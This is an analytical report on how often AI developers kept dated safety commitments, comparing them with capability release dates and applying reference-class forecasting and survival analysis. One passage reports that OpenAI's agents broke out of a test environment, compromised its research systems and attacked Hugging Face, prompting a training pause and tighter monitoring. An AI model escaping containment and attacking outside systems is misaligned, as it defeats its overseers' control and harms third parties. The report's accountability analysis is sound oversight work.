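The table scores each document as it stood on delivery. Meta's framework therefore counts as kept, although Meta later weakened or dropped its commitment to pause. Scoring the later text instead would lower the number of promises kept from 14 to 13. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called this kind of change "moving the goalposts". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that its reviewers share that concern. Stelling and colleagues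 warn that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat when a company doesn't publish a log of its changes and the reasons for them.

### Near dates and distant ones

Developers kept promises with near dates much more often than the rest.

| When the promise fell due | Promises | Kept in full |
|---|---|---|
| On a date within six months | 10 | 7 |
| On a later date, Seoul frameworks | 13 | 3 |
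| On a later date, other promises | 5 | 1 |
| When an event occurred | 11 | 3 |

Distant dates may have a worse record because they are harder to predict, but there are at least two other explanations. Developers give near dates to work that is easy or nearly done. Three of the seven near-date successes were small first steps on Anthropic's roadmap, and without them the near-date record is four out of seven. Anthropic also made eight of the ten near-date promises, so the comparison is partly between companies. Anthropic kept six of its eight near-date promises and one of its two distant ones, while OpenAI kept one of two and none of three. Both companies did better on near dates, but the numbers are tiny.

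A clear definition of what counts as finished may matter as much as a near deadline. Anthropic's red-teaming goal was a research problem with a ten-month deadline, but it had a single test of success. The Constitution goal was due three months earlier and combined several kinds of work, some of which Anthropic dropped. OpenAI promised a short list of parental controls and delivered nearly all of it, whereas its plan to launch "as many of these improvements as possible" did not commit it to any particular feature.

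The thirteen companies had the same 265 days to produce their Seoul frameworks and the same text to work from, but the results ranged from a full framework a week early to nothing at all. Since the time allowed and the wording were the same for everyone, they can't explain the difference. It must come from the companies themselves, whether from their experience, their staff or how much they cared.

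Promises due on an event rather than a date did badly partly because keeping one can mean holding back a product and losing revenue. Both of the disputed promises in the table were also of this kind.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, has long argued that bad forecasts come from both unintentional errors in judgment and deliberate distortion. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) calls these cognitive bias and political bias. Cognitive bias should matter most in small projects that get little attention from powerful people. Political bias should grow with the stakes, because a low estimate can win approval or money.

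Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, attribute deliberate distortion in forecasts to incentives. Forecasters know more than the people who rely on their forecasts, want different things, and may have left their jobs by the time the result is known. Most of this applies to companies that publicly promise safety work. They get credit when they announce the work, and outsiders can't see how many people are doing it.

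Infrastructure planners usually have a fixed project to build, so Flyvbjerg's two explanations leave out two things that often happen at AI companies. A company may make a promise sincerely and then move the staff to other work, or events may remove the reason for the promise.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | Promises that fit best |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | Staff believe the date, begin promptly, are surprised by the delay and deliver late, project after project | Trusted contacts, xAI's framework |
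| Strategic misrepresentation | The announcement brings a benefit, little work begins and the company stops mentioning it | Media Manager, possibly the compute pledge and the four missing Seoul frameworks |
| Changed priorities | Work begins as announced, then staff or computing power go to something else | The secure-environment study, Superalignment |
| Altered conditions | Something the company couldn't foresee makes the promise pointless or harmful, and it says so | Anthropic's routine check of training data, possibly its pause commitment |

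There are fewer good examples of the planning fallacy than one might expect, and the best is OpenAI's trusted contacts feature. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published on 27 February, nearly two months after the original window closed, said the feature was coming "soon". It arrived 69 days later. These delays are what one would expect from a team that was making progress but kept underestimating the remaining work. But if OpenAI picked the original date before anyone had designed the feature, that date was not a real forecast. xAI had no record of its own to ignore, although it could have looked at how long other companies took.

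**Strategic misrepresentation** fits Media Manager better than anything else in the table, because there is direct testimony that little work took place. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) quotes TechCrunch's finding that people at OpenAI rarely saw the tool as an important launch, and a former employee's remark that "I don't think it was a priority". PetaPixel reports that Ed Newton-Rex, a critic of how AI companies use creative work, predicted that most creators would never hear of the tool but that OpenAI would cite it in its defence. By January 2025 OpenAI had stopped mentioning the tool.

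None of this proves that OpenAI knew in May 2024 that the tool wouldn't arrive. A policy team can announce a product in good faith and then fail to persuade anyone to build it. The announcement was a misrepresentation only if whoever chose the date didn't expect to meet it, and nobody outside the company has evidence about that. The same lack of evidence weakens the case against the Seoul signatories that published nothing.

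The construction researchers Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui raise similar doubts about Flyvbjerg's own conclusions. They are quoted by TransportXtra as saying that his sample of projects was unrepresentative and that the starting point for measuring overruns was ambiguous. They accept that deception and unjustified optimism sometimes contribute to overruns, but see no evidence that these are the main causes. The objection about starting points also applies to AI developers' plans, because the secure-environment study is late only if one counts from the first announcement.

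**Changed priorities** are the best-documented reason for delays, because companies are willing to admit to them. Anthropic's explanation for postponing the secure-environment study was that the resources had moved to its broader security programme. This can be tested, because the extra resources should have helped that programme get further. In May 2026 Anthropic expected "significant progress" on it within months, but the October log doesn't show how much it made, only that Anthropic had added datacentre security and platform security to the list. The programme is due in July 2027, and a good result then would support the explanation.

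Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble with OpenAI's compute pledge began, so it is unclear whether the cause was changed priorities or misrepresentation. Most of them said the trouble grew worse after the attempt to fire Altman, which led to the team losing Sutskever, its only member with enough influence to argue for its share. In that case, the team lost an internal contest that it might have won under other circumstances. If the one dissenting source is right that the team was short of chips from the start, the company never seriously tried to supply them.

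**Changed conditions** are the most flattering explanation for a company and need the most careful scrutiny. The explanation is easy to accept in some cases. Anthropic stopped a routine check of its training data after finding that the check turned up nothing new, and few people would want it to continue just to keep a promise. The pause commitment is harder to judge. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead".

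Competition was hardly a surprise, though. Gallagher points out that the policy researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate a costly pause. Anthropic had also written an exception for reckless competitors into the first version of its policy, so competition is hard to count as a changed condition. It's fairer to say that Anthropic underestimated how strong the pressure would become. That is closer to the planning fallacy, except that Anthropic misjudged its own future willingness to keep to the policy, not how long a task would take.

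Some failures fit none of the four, and theories of forecasting don't help much in explaining them. xAI ran its honesty test on schedule but released a model that failed it. Google and OpenAI disagreed with their critics about what the rules required.

### Why steady lateness is a poor description

The developers' record does not fit the pattern expected if sincere optimism were the main problem, with most projects running somewhat late. Buehler and colleagues found that pattern among the students they studied, who took 64% longer on average to finish their theses than they had predicted.

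Overrun ratios are available for 18 promises that had a calendar date and that developers eventually delivered. Fourteen have a ratio of 1 or less, and the median is about 0.99. The other four are Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests at 1.03, xAI's framework at 1.7, trusted contacts at 2.1 and the secure-environment study at 4.2. Media Manager and the four Seoul frameworks that never appeared all have ratios above 2, but including them leaves the median at about 1.

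Developers have tended either to deliver very close to the date or to miss it by a wide margin. A team that sincerely underestimates a task would usually finish a few weeks late, but there are hardly any cases like that. The two clusters look more like the result of a decision by the company, which finishes the work on time if it treats the date as important and puts it off otherwise.

The planning fallacy may not show up in these figures, because a team that has underestimated the work can still meet a fixed deadline by cutting the scope. Three of the six Seoul frameworks that met the deadline lacked required content, and Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard just before activating it. In cases like these, the teams may have been too optimistic about how much they could do by the date, which a ratio based on dates alone can't show.

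The planning fallacy explains Superalignment and Google's late model card particularly poorly, because OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team early and Google never promised a date for the card.

The remedy depends on why a plan slipped. A sincere planner can make better estimates by looking at how long similar work took. That won't help when a planner deliberately gives a wrong date, which is why Flyvbjerg (2022) recommends changing planners' incentives as well as their methods. If the plan slipped because priorities changed, a better estimate won't help either, but a guarantee of staff or money that managers can't easily withdraw would.

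### What internal records would settle

Telling these explanations apart requires information that no developer has published:

- the date that the people doing the work expected on the day of the announcement, and how confident they were
- who chose the public date, and for what reason
- how many staff and chips the project had then and in each later month
- how long the same team's earlier projects had taken, compared with its estimates

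Suppose a company promises a safeguard by June and delivers it in September. If its engineers also expected June, kept their staff, and had finished earlier projects late, the planning fallacy explains the delay. If they privately expected December, the company misrepresented the date, even though the safeguard arrived earlier than they expected. If they expected June but lost half the team in April, the delay came from a change in priorities.

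Buehler and colleagues collected their students' sincere predictions in advance, so they could compare them with the results. Asking AI developers' employees afterwards what they had expected is less reliable, since people tend to remember having had doubts. Answering candidly has also been risky for employees. Kahn reported that OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork.

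Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company with deeper access to internal information than outside testers usually get. Evaluators like these could record a team's private forecast when a company announces a date and publish it once the date has passed, without revealing anything sensitive about the safeguard.

### Which promises enter the record

Watchdogs and journalists look for broken promises, and companies publicise the ones they keep, so a count based on public reports can be far off. Suppose developers make 100 promises and keep 80 of them. If half of the broken promises but only a tenth of the kept ones attract attention, the public record contains ten failures and eight successes. Someone counting from that record would conclude that developers break 56% of their promises, when the true figure is 20%.

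Two groups in the table mostly avoid this problem. The Seoul row covers every original signatory that still had a framework to write, and the roadmap includes every goal whose outcome is known. Developers kept nine of those 21 promises in full (43%). They kept five of the other 18 (28%), many of which became known because a critic complained. Press attention would produce a difference in this direction, but the 21 promises also involve different kinds of work from the other 18.

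The Midas Project has collected evidence in both ways. Its dashboard, Watchtower, tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them, so a promise that is kept may never appear there. For its Seoul tracker, the group graded all sixteen original signatories and also listed strengths, such as the attention several companies gave to biological weapons and deceptive models. The Seoul tracker is better evidence of how often companies fail, even for readers who disagree with its grades.

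Anthropic's roadmap has the opposite bias. The company chose which goals to announce and may have left out work it doubted it could finish. It also reports its own results.

Selection can cause overruns even when nobody is optimistic. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed that the pattern Flyvbjerg attributed to deliberate misrepresentation can arise from the way projects are chosen. For example, suppose two safeguards would each take 100 days, and the engineers' estimate for each is equally likely to be 70, 100 or 130 days, so the estimates are right on average. If managers always announce the safeguard with the shorter estimate, the average announced time is about 87 days, and the work runs about 15% over. An AI company may be making this kind of choice when it decides which plans to publicise and which to keep quiet until they are finished.

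Companies avoid criticism and publicity about delays when their plans have no dates. Nobody can show that OpenAI was late in routing sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, or that Anthropic is late with its larger data-retention project. The White House commitments also had no dates, and no mechanism for checking whether companies carried them out. Wang and colleagues want companies that report on such commitments to make clear whether they would have done the same work anyway.

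The table is built from dated promises, which penalises the developers most willing to be checked. Anthropic accounts for 13 of the 39 promises, largely because it publishes dates and keeps the old wording of its promises. A company that made no checkable promises wouldn't appear in the table.

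## How capability roadmaps fared by comparison

AI developers may miss safety deadlines simply because they are bad at meeting any deadlines. One way to test this is to score their capability roadmaps (the dates they announce for more capable models or systems) by the same rule as their safety promises.

### Twelve dates for models

The comparison covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, all of which made safety promises in the same period. An announcement counts if, between January 2024 and December 2025, the company or a senior executive publicly promised a named language model or research system and gave a date that outsiders could check. The date had to be at least 30 days away, because no dated safety promise in the count had a shorter deadline.

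The dates below come from company announcements and executives' public statements. "Early 2025" means by the end of March, as it did for OpenAI's Media Manager, and "summer" means by the end of August.

| Model or system | Announced | First checkable date | Delivered | Timing | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 9 April 2024 | Within a month | 18 April 2024 | On time | 0.30 |
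| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 20 June 2024 | By the end of 2024 | 4 November 2024 | On time | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Opus (Anthropic) | 20 June 2024 | By the end of 2024 | Never released | Late, censored | – |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | 1 July 2024 | August 2024 | 13 August 2024 | On time | 0.70 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 1 July 2024 | End of 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 48 days late | 1.26 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 30 October 2024 | Early 2025 | 5 April 2025 | 5 days late | 1.03 |
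| Gemini 2.0 Flash, general release (Google) | 11 December 2024 | January 2025 | 5 February 2025 | 5 days late | 1.10 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 20 December 2024 | About the end of January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | On time | 1.00 |
| Open-weight model (OpenAI) | 10 June 2025 | Summer 2025 | 5 August 2025 | On time | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 18 June 2025 | Summer 2025 | 7 August 2025 | On time | 0.68 |
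| Grok 5 (xAI) | August 2025 | End of 2025 | Still in training in January 2026 | Late, censored | – |
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | 28 October 2025 | September 2026 | Declared reached on 6 September 2026 | On time, by OpenAI's own grading | 0.93 |

Developers met seven of the twelve dates. The three models that arrived late had overrun ratios between 1.03 and 1.26, as one would expect if teams kept working and finished a little later than they had hoped. These delays fit the planning fallacy better than most of the safety delays, because late safety promises more often took about twice as long as planned or were never kept.

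The scoring is generous to OpenAI in two cases. Altman said in February 2025 that GPT-5 was "months" away, and in March that the open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, would arrive in the "coming months". Neither phrase gives a date to check, so the table uses the dates he gave in June, when much of the work was presumably done. His June post about the open-weight model also ruled out a release that month, which suggests that OpenAI had been aiming for June. With a June deadline, the model would be 36 days late and the total would fall to six of twelve.

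Two well-known cases don't meet the conditions. Meta previewed a very large model called Behemoth in April 2025 but gave no public release date. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that Meta had moved its internal target from April to June and then postponed the release to the autumn or later. Behemoth would probably be a clear miss if outsiders could score internal dates. In late April 2025 Musk promised Grok 3.5 for the following week, which is too little notice to qualify, and xAI never released it. The notice requirement also excludes a success, OpenAI's release of its o3 and o4-mini models 12 days after Altman said they were probably a couple of weeks away.

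### Most of the contrast comes from OpenAI

The same five companies made 17 safety promises with calendar deadlines.

| Company | Dated safety promises kept in full | Capability dates met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Anthropic | 7 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Meta | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| xAI | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Google | None to score | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 9 of 17 (53%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |

The totals for safety and capability promises are almost the same. Among promises due within six months, the companies kept seven of ten for safety and five of nine for capabilities. So there is no sign here that AI developers in general meet their deadlines for models but miss them for safeguards.

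OpenAI is the exception, but its safety and capability promises are hard to compare. Three of its five safety deadlines were more than six months away when announced, including one that was four years away. Its dates for o3-mini, GPT-5 and the open-weight model were all less than three months away. OpenAI also met its nearest safety deadline, for parental controls.

Capability dates are easier to meet in one respect, because companies rarely say in advance how good a model will be. A disappointing model released on time therefore counts as a success. Two of the eight safety misses were only reductions in scope, which would rarely show up in the capability list. That list is also incomplete, and people remember famous models and delays better than routine ones.

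### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's goal of building an automated research intern is the capability goal most like a safety research programme, because it had a distant deadline and nobody knew for certain how to reach it. Altman announced it in a livestream on 28 October 2025. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he said OpenAI thought it "plausible" that it would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust" of the company's research programme. The Information described the dates as a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

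OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. If "by September" meant before the month began, OpenAI was six days late, with an overrun ratio of 1.02.

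OpenAI published several kinds of evidence:

- By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.
- The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.
- Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025.
- Agents had taken over so much troubleshooting that one support team stopped holding office hours.
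- Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths.

Most of these figures measure activity. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) explains that 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of agents running for every eight hours of human work. Many agents can run at once, and their hours count whether or not they achieve anything. Three agents that each spend eight hours failing to fix the same bug add three agent-workdays without producing any research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) therefore overstates the figure by calling it more than three days of "research output". The rise in experiments is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025.

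The success rates are more relevant, but OpenAI qualified them heavily. In the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This fits the definition, which allows for human direction, and human interns need help too. But the definition also covers tasks that take a few days, and OpenAI wrote that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

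According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI also reported in November that agents had completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did much better at checking on training runs than at complex programming for the systems that run models, where they failed 75% of the time.

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The objection is fair, because Altman's announcement described the goal only as "intern-level", which could mean many things. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) took the overall plan to mean AI that could handle entire research projects by itself, and the September definition requires much less than that. Anthropic also graded its own red-teaming goal, but it had published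 the standard of success seven months before it announced the result.

The definition is still a reasonable description of what interns do, and OpenAI volunteered the figures that critics used against it. The goal counts as met on time, although nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

The same problem could arise with the March 2028 goal, which OpenAI has worded in several ways. In October 2025, the company spoke of "a true automated AI researcher" and said it wanted to "define what that means" (TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*). By June 2026, according to 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), a Chinese article about OpenAI's latest plan, the company believed that AI might be doing a considerable part of its research alongside its staff by March 2028. In September, OpenAI described a system that would work "under human supervision". A system could satisfy the June wording without being able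 to run a research project alone. The goal is still pending, and a fair assessment in 2028 would start from the October 2025 wording.

### Company plans and forecasts about AI

Altman's word "plausible" makes the intern goal sound partly like a forecast of how fast AI would improve, whereas the planning fallacy is about predicting one's own work. A company that announces a release date can assign more staff, reduce the scope or decide that the model is ready. Someone who predicts when machines will match human intelligence is mostly predicting what other people will do.

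Lists of failed AI predictions often mix people's plans for their own companies with predictions about a whole industry. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* collects 44 statements made by 30 people between 1950 and 2025. Musk's promise of a million robotaxis in 2020 was a plan for his own company, Tesla, whereas Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code was about the whole software industry. All but two of the 44 statements were too optimistic, but this doesn't show that people usually expect AI too soon, because the list includes only statements that missed their deadlines.

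Some recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up AI research substantially by late 2026, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A company can therefore be too optimistic about its own safety work while underestimating AI progress in general. This combination is dangerous because models that need safeguards arrive sooner than expected, while the safeguards are late.

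### On time but too late

A safeguard can meet its calendar deadline and still come too late if models have advanced faster than the plan assumed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei used this argument to call on companies to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes it possible to estimate the size of the problem. A small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen staff, and compared the company's recent progress on well-specified tasks with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

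Suppose a company promises a safeguard in 12 months. At the old pace, its models would need 15 months to become dangerous enough to require it, so the plan has three months to spare. The margin at any other pace is:

margin = (15 months ÷ speed-up) − 12 months

If models improve twice as fast, they reach the dangerous level after 7.5 months. The safeguard arrives on the promised day, with an overrun ratio of 1, but people have already been exposed to the danger for 4.5 months.

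| Speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Models reach the dangerous level after | Safeguard arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No acceleration | 15 months | 3 months before it's needed |
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 13.6 months | 1.6 months before |
| 1.4 | METR's analysis with all developers' models included | 10.7 months | 1.3 months after |
| 2.0 | METR's main estimate | 7.5 months | 4.5 months after |
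| 3.0 | A figure METR would not find surprising | 5 months | 7 months after |

In this example, a capability speed-up of 1.25 times or more uses up the whole three-month margin. If capability development went twice as fast, the safety team would have to finish in 4.5 months instead of 12 to keep that margin.

The same AI tools may also speed up safety work. If models improve twice as fast, the safeguard in the example is ready in time as long as the safety team works at least 1.6 times as fast as planned. OpenAI hopes for a similar speedup and writes that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research. Outsiders have little evidence about whether AI tools are speeding up capabilities work or safety work more. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study before METR reached a conclusion, according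 to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR's estimate is uncertain. It rests partly on a benchmark index that rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the conclusion. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The ability to help make a biological weapon, for example, might improve faster or slower than scores on such tasks.

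Even so, a good delivery record is only partly reassuring. Anthropic finished its automated red-teaming system 87 days before its deadline, but whether that was early enough depends on what its models could do by October 2026. Anthropic may have allowed for some acceleration in capabilities when it set the date.

### Capability work that waited for safety

A company whose safeguards are behind schedule can also delay its models, as developers have done several times. Amodei said in a conversation published by the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model to allow more safety tests, and OpenAI released it 25 days later.

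OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 came after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Some other research continued.

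On 7 August, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework, and moved work on the model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. If those two groups account for all the work OpenAI measured, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the processors, and total use fell by about 2%.

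The restrictions therefore slowed work on the most dangerous model but hardly reduced the total amount of training. OpenAI similarly wrote that when new controls arrive, computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". The pause also didn't make the company miss its capability deadline. OpenAI began releasing Astra around the start of September and declared the intern goal met within days.

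On 30 November 2026, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. He said the delay was not a response to an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he put the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

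One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be moving on to later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Another replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were false. Anthropic had never announced when pretraining would start, so outsiders can't measure the delay against an earlier date.

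Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pause "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the pause will make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group's model predicts a median delay of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, so most of the six weeks isn't lost.

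The group expects more from another of Anthropic's measures, an experiment in which the company waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's model to study superintelligence and found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using their previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two".

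These estimates come from one forecasting model and cover only when dangerous capabilities arrive. A training delay can also help by giving a safety team time to finish its work. Anyone who steals a model's weights has a permanent copy, so security is worth more if it is ready before training begins than if it is ready six weeks later. As with OpenAI's adult mode, a late product may mean that a company is taking a safeguard seriously.

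## Forecasting safety deadlines from past delivery

Ten safety deadlines fall between 15 December 2026 and 1 July 2027. Anthropic set five of them in its roadmap, and the other five come from an agreement between the White House and six AI companies. Anyone planning around these dates can use reference-class forecasting, starting from how often developers kept similar promises.

### How the method works

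Flyvbjerg turned Kahneman and Tversky's advice into a three-step procedure for large construction projects. The third step appears separately here because it involves a judgement that planners can easily get wrong.

1. Choose a class of past projects similar to the new one. For a promised jailbreak filter, the class might be every safeguard that the same company has announced with a date.
2. Find out how those projects ended, including how widely the results were spread.
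3. Place the new project in that distribution. Without further information, it is as likely to be late as any other member of the class.
4. Adjust the forecast if the new project is riskier or safer than the rest. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that optimism can return at this point unless the adjustment rests on objective evidence.

The method moves the planners' best guess towards the class average and widens their range of possible outcomes to match the range in the class. Planners then decide how much risk of an overrun they can accept. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives the example of a British rail project first estimated at £4 billion. Planners who accept a 50% risk of overrun should add £1.6 billion, or 40%. If they accept only a 10% risk, they should add £2.7 billion, or 68%. The same reasoning works for time, so a team that accepts less risk of being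 late needs a longer allowance.

The allowance should shrink as the plan becomes more definite. Yael Grushka-Cockayne of Harvard Business School reports in BusinessDay that British rail projects need an adjustment of 64% in the early stages of definition but only 4% once the detailed design is complete. A similar difference in how definite the plans were may help explain why OpenAI delivered parental controls on time and trusted contacts late.

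The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in the summer of 2004, according to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013). *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among the other places that have used it, and cites Kahneman's view that no other advice improves forecast accuracy more.

Some direct evidence suggests that the method works. In 2016 the project-management researchers Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared it with two common forecasting techniques on data from real projects, and it was the most accurate for both cost and time. Buehler and colleagues' results were more mixed. Applying the past record removed the students' average optimism but did not make individual predictions more accurate. The method may therefore be better at estimating what share of promises will slip than at identifying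 which ones.

### Overruns in construction and software

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues studied 258 transport projects and found average cost overruns of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Critics dispute how representative his samples are. In 2011 he and Alexander Budzier reported an average cost overrun of 27% for 1,471 IT projects. That average understates the risk of extreme overruns, because about one project in six exceeded its budget by an average of 200% and its schedule by almost 70%.

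*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) describes the same pattern as a power law, in which most overruns are small and a few are enormous. It attributes this to dependencies between the parts of an IT system, which let a small problem spread. A manager who assumes that overruns follow a bell curve will badly underestimate the chance of a very large one.

Reference class forecasting only requires a suitable class of past projects, and AI developers now have a delivery record of their own. The 40% that British railway projects needed added to their schedules is not a good basis for scheduling an interpretability project. Software is the closest of the older classes because many safeguards are software, and because AI developers' deliveries on dated promises also cluster around the deadline, with a few very long delays.

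Research deadlines are harder to forecast this way. Anthropic finished its red-teaming research in 72% of the time it had allowed, while OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team less than a quarter of the way through a four-year timeline. Results this different justify widening the range of forecast dates more than moving the forecast later. No projects comparable to aligning a superintelligence have been completed, so the method can't usefully forecast when that will be done.

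### Counting promises that are still unfinished

A forecaster who looks only at finished work will be too optimistic, because the slowest projects are the most likely to be left out. Suppose a company promises six safeguards, each within 100 days. It delivers four, after 90, 100, 150 and 240 days. The other two are still unfinished when their records end, at day 120 and day 300.

The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool in medical research, uses the unfinished projects for as long as anyone observed them. At each delivery, it multiplies the share still undelivered by the fraction of open projects that did not finish that day:

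new share = old share × (1 − deliveries that day ÷ projects still open)

| Day | What happens | Projects open just before | Estimated share undelivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | One delivery | 6 | 83% |
| 100 | One delivery | 5 | 67% |
| 120 | One record ends, unfinished | 4 | 67% |
| 150 | One delivery | 3 | 44% |
| 240 | One delivery | 2 | 22% |
| 300 | One record ends, unfinished | 1 | 22% |

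Plotting the last column against time gives a survival curve, which puts the chance of delivery within the promised 100 days at 33%. Excluding the two unfinished safeguards from the data would raise this to 50%, because two of the four finished ones met the deadline. It would also imply that every safeguard is delivered by day 240, whereas the curve gives a 22% chance that a safeguard is still unfinished then.

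Correcting for undelivered promises makes a large difference in the real data too. Of the 18 delivered safety promises with a date and an overrun ratio, 14 (78%) arrived by the first date. Adding Media Manager and the four missing Seoul frameworks lowers the share to 14 of 23 (61%). These figures measure only timing, and some of the documents counted as delivered have little substance.

The method assumes that an unfinished project is as likely to finish as the others still open. That is doubtful for Media Manager, which OpenAI has probably abandoned. If a forecaster treats such a project as merely delayed, the curve will still overestimate the chance of delivery.

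### From eight goals to a probability

On the strict count, Anthropic met six of the eight roadmap promises whose outcomes are known, so the simplest forecast is a 75% chance that it will meet its next goal. But raw shares are unreliable in small samples. For example, a company that had made only two promises and kept both would get a forecast of 100%.

The rule of succession, which dates from the eighteenth century, avoids this. It assumes that before any results came in, every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. After *k* successes in *n* attempts, a possible rate *p* has a weight proportional to *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The average of all the possible rates, using those weights, is:

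chance of success next time = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The effect is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For Anthropic, it gives 7 ÷ 10, or 70%. But eight results leave the underlying rate very uncertain, with a 90% credible interval from about 45% to 90%.

The choice of class and tally also changes the forecast.

| Class and tally | Kept | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
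| Roadmap, lenient count | 7 of 8 | 80% |
| Roadmap, strict count | 6 of 8 | 70% |
| All of Anthropic's dated safety promises | 7 of 10 | 67% |
| Roadmap, counting the security projects' launch as a day late | 5 of 8 | 60% |
| Roadmap, strict count without the three easy first steps | 3 of 5 | 57% |
| Dated safety promises by five companies | 9 of 17 | 53% |
| All 39 promises, strict count | 14 of 39 | 37% |

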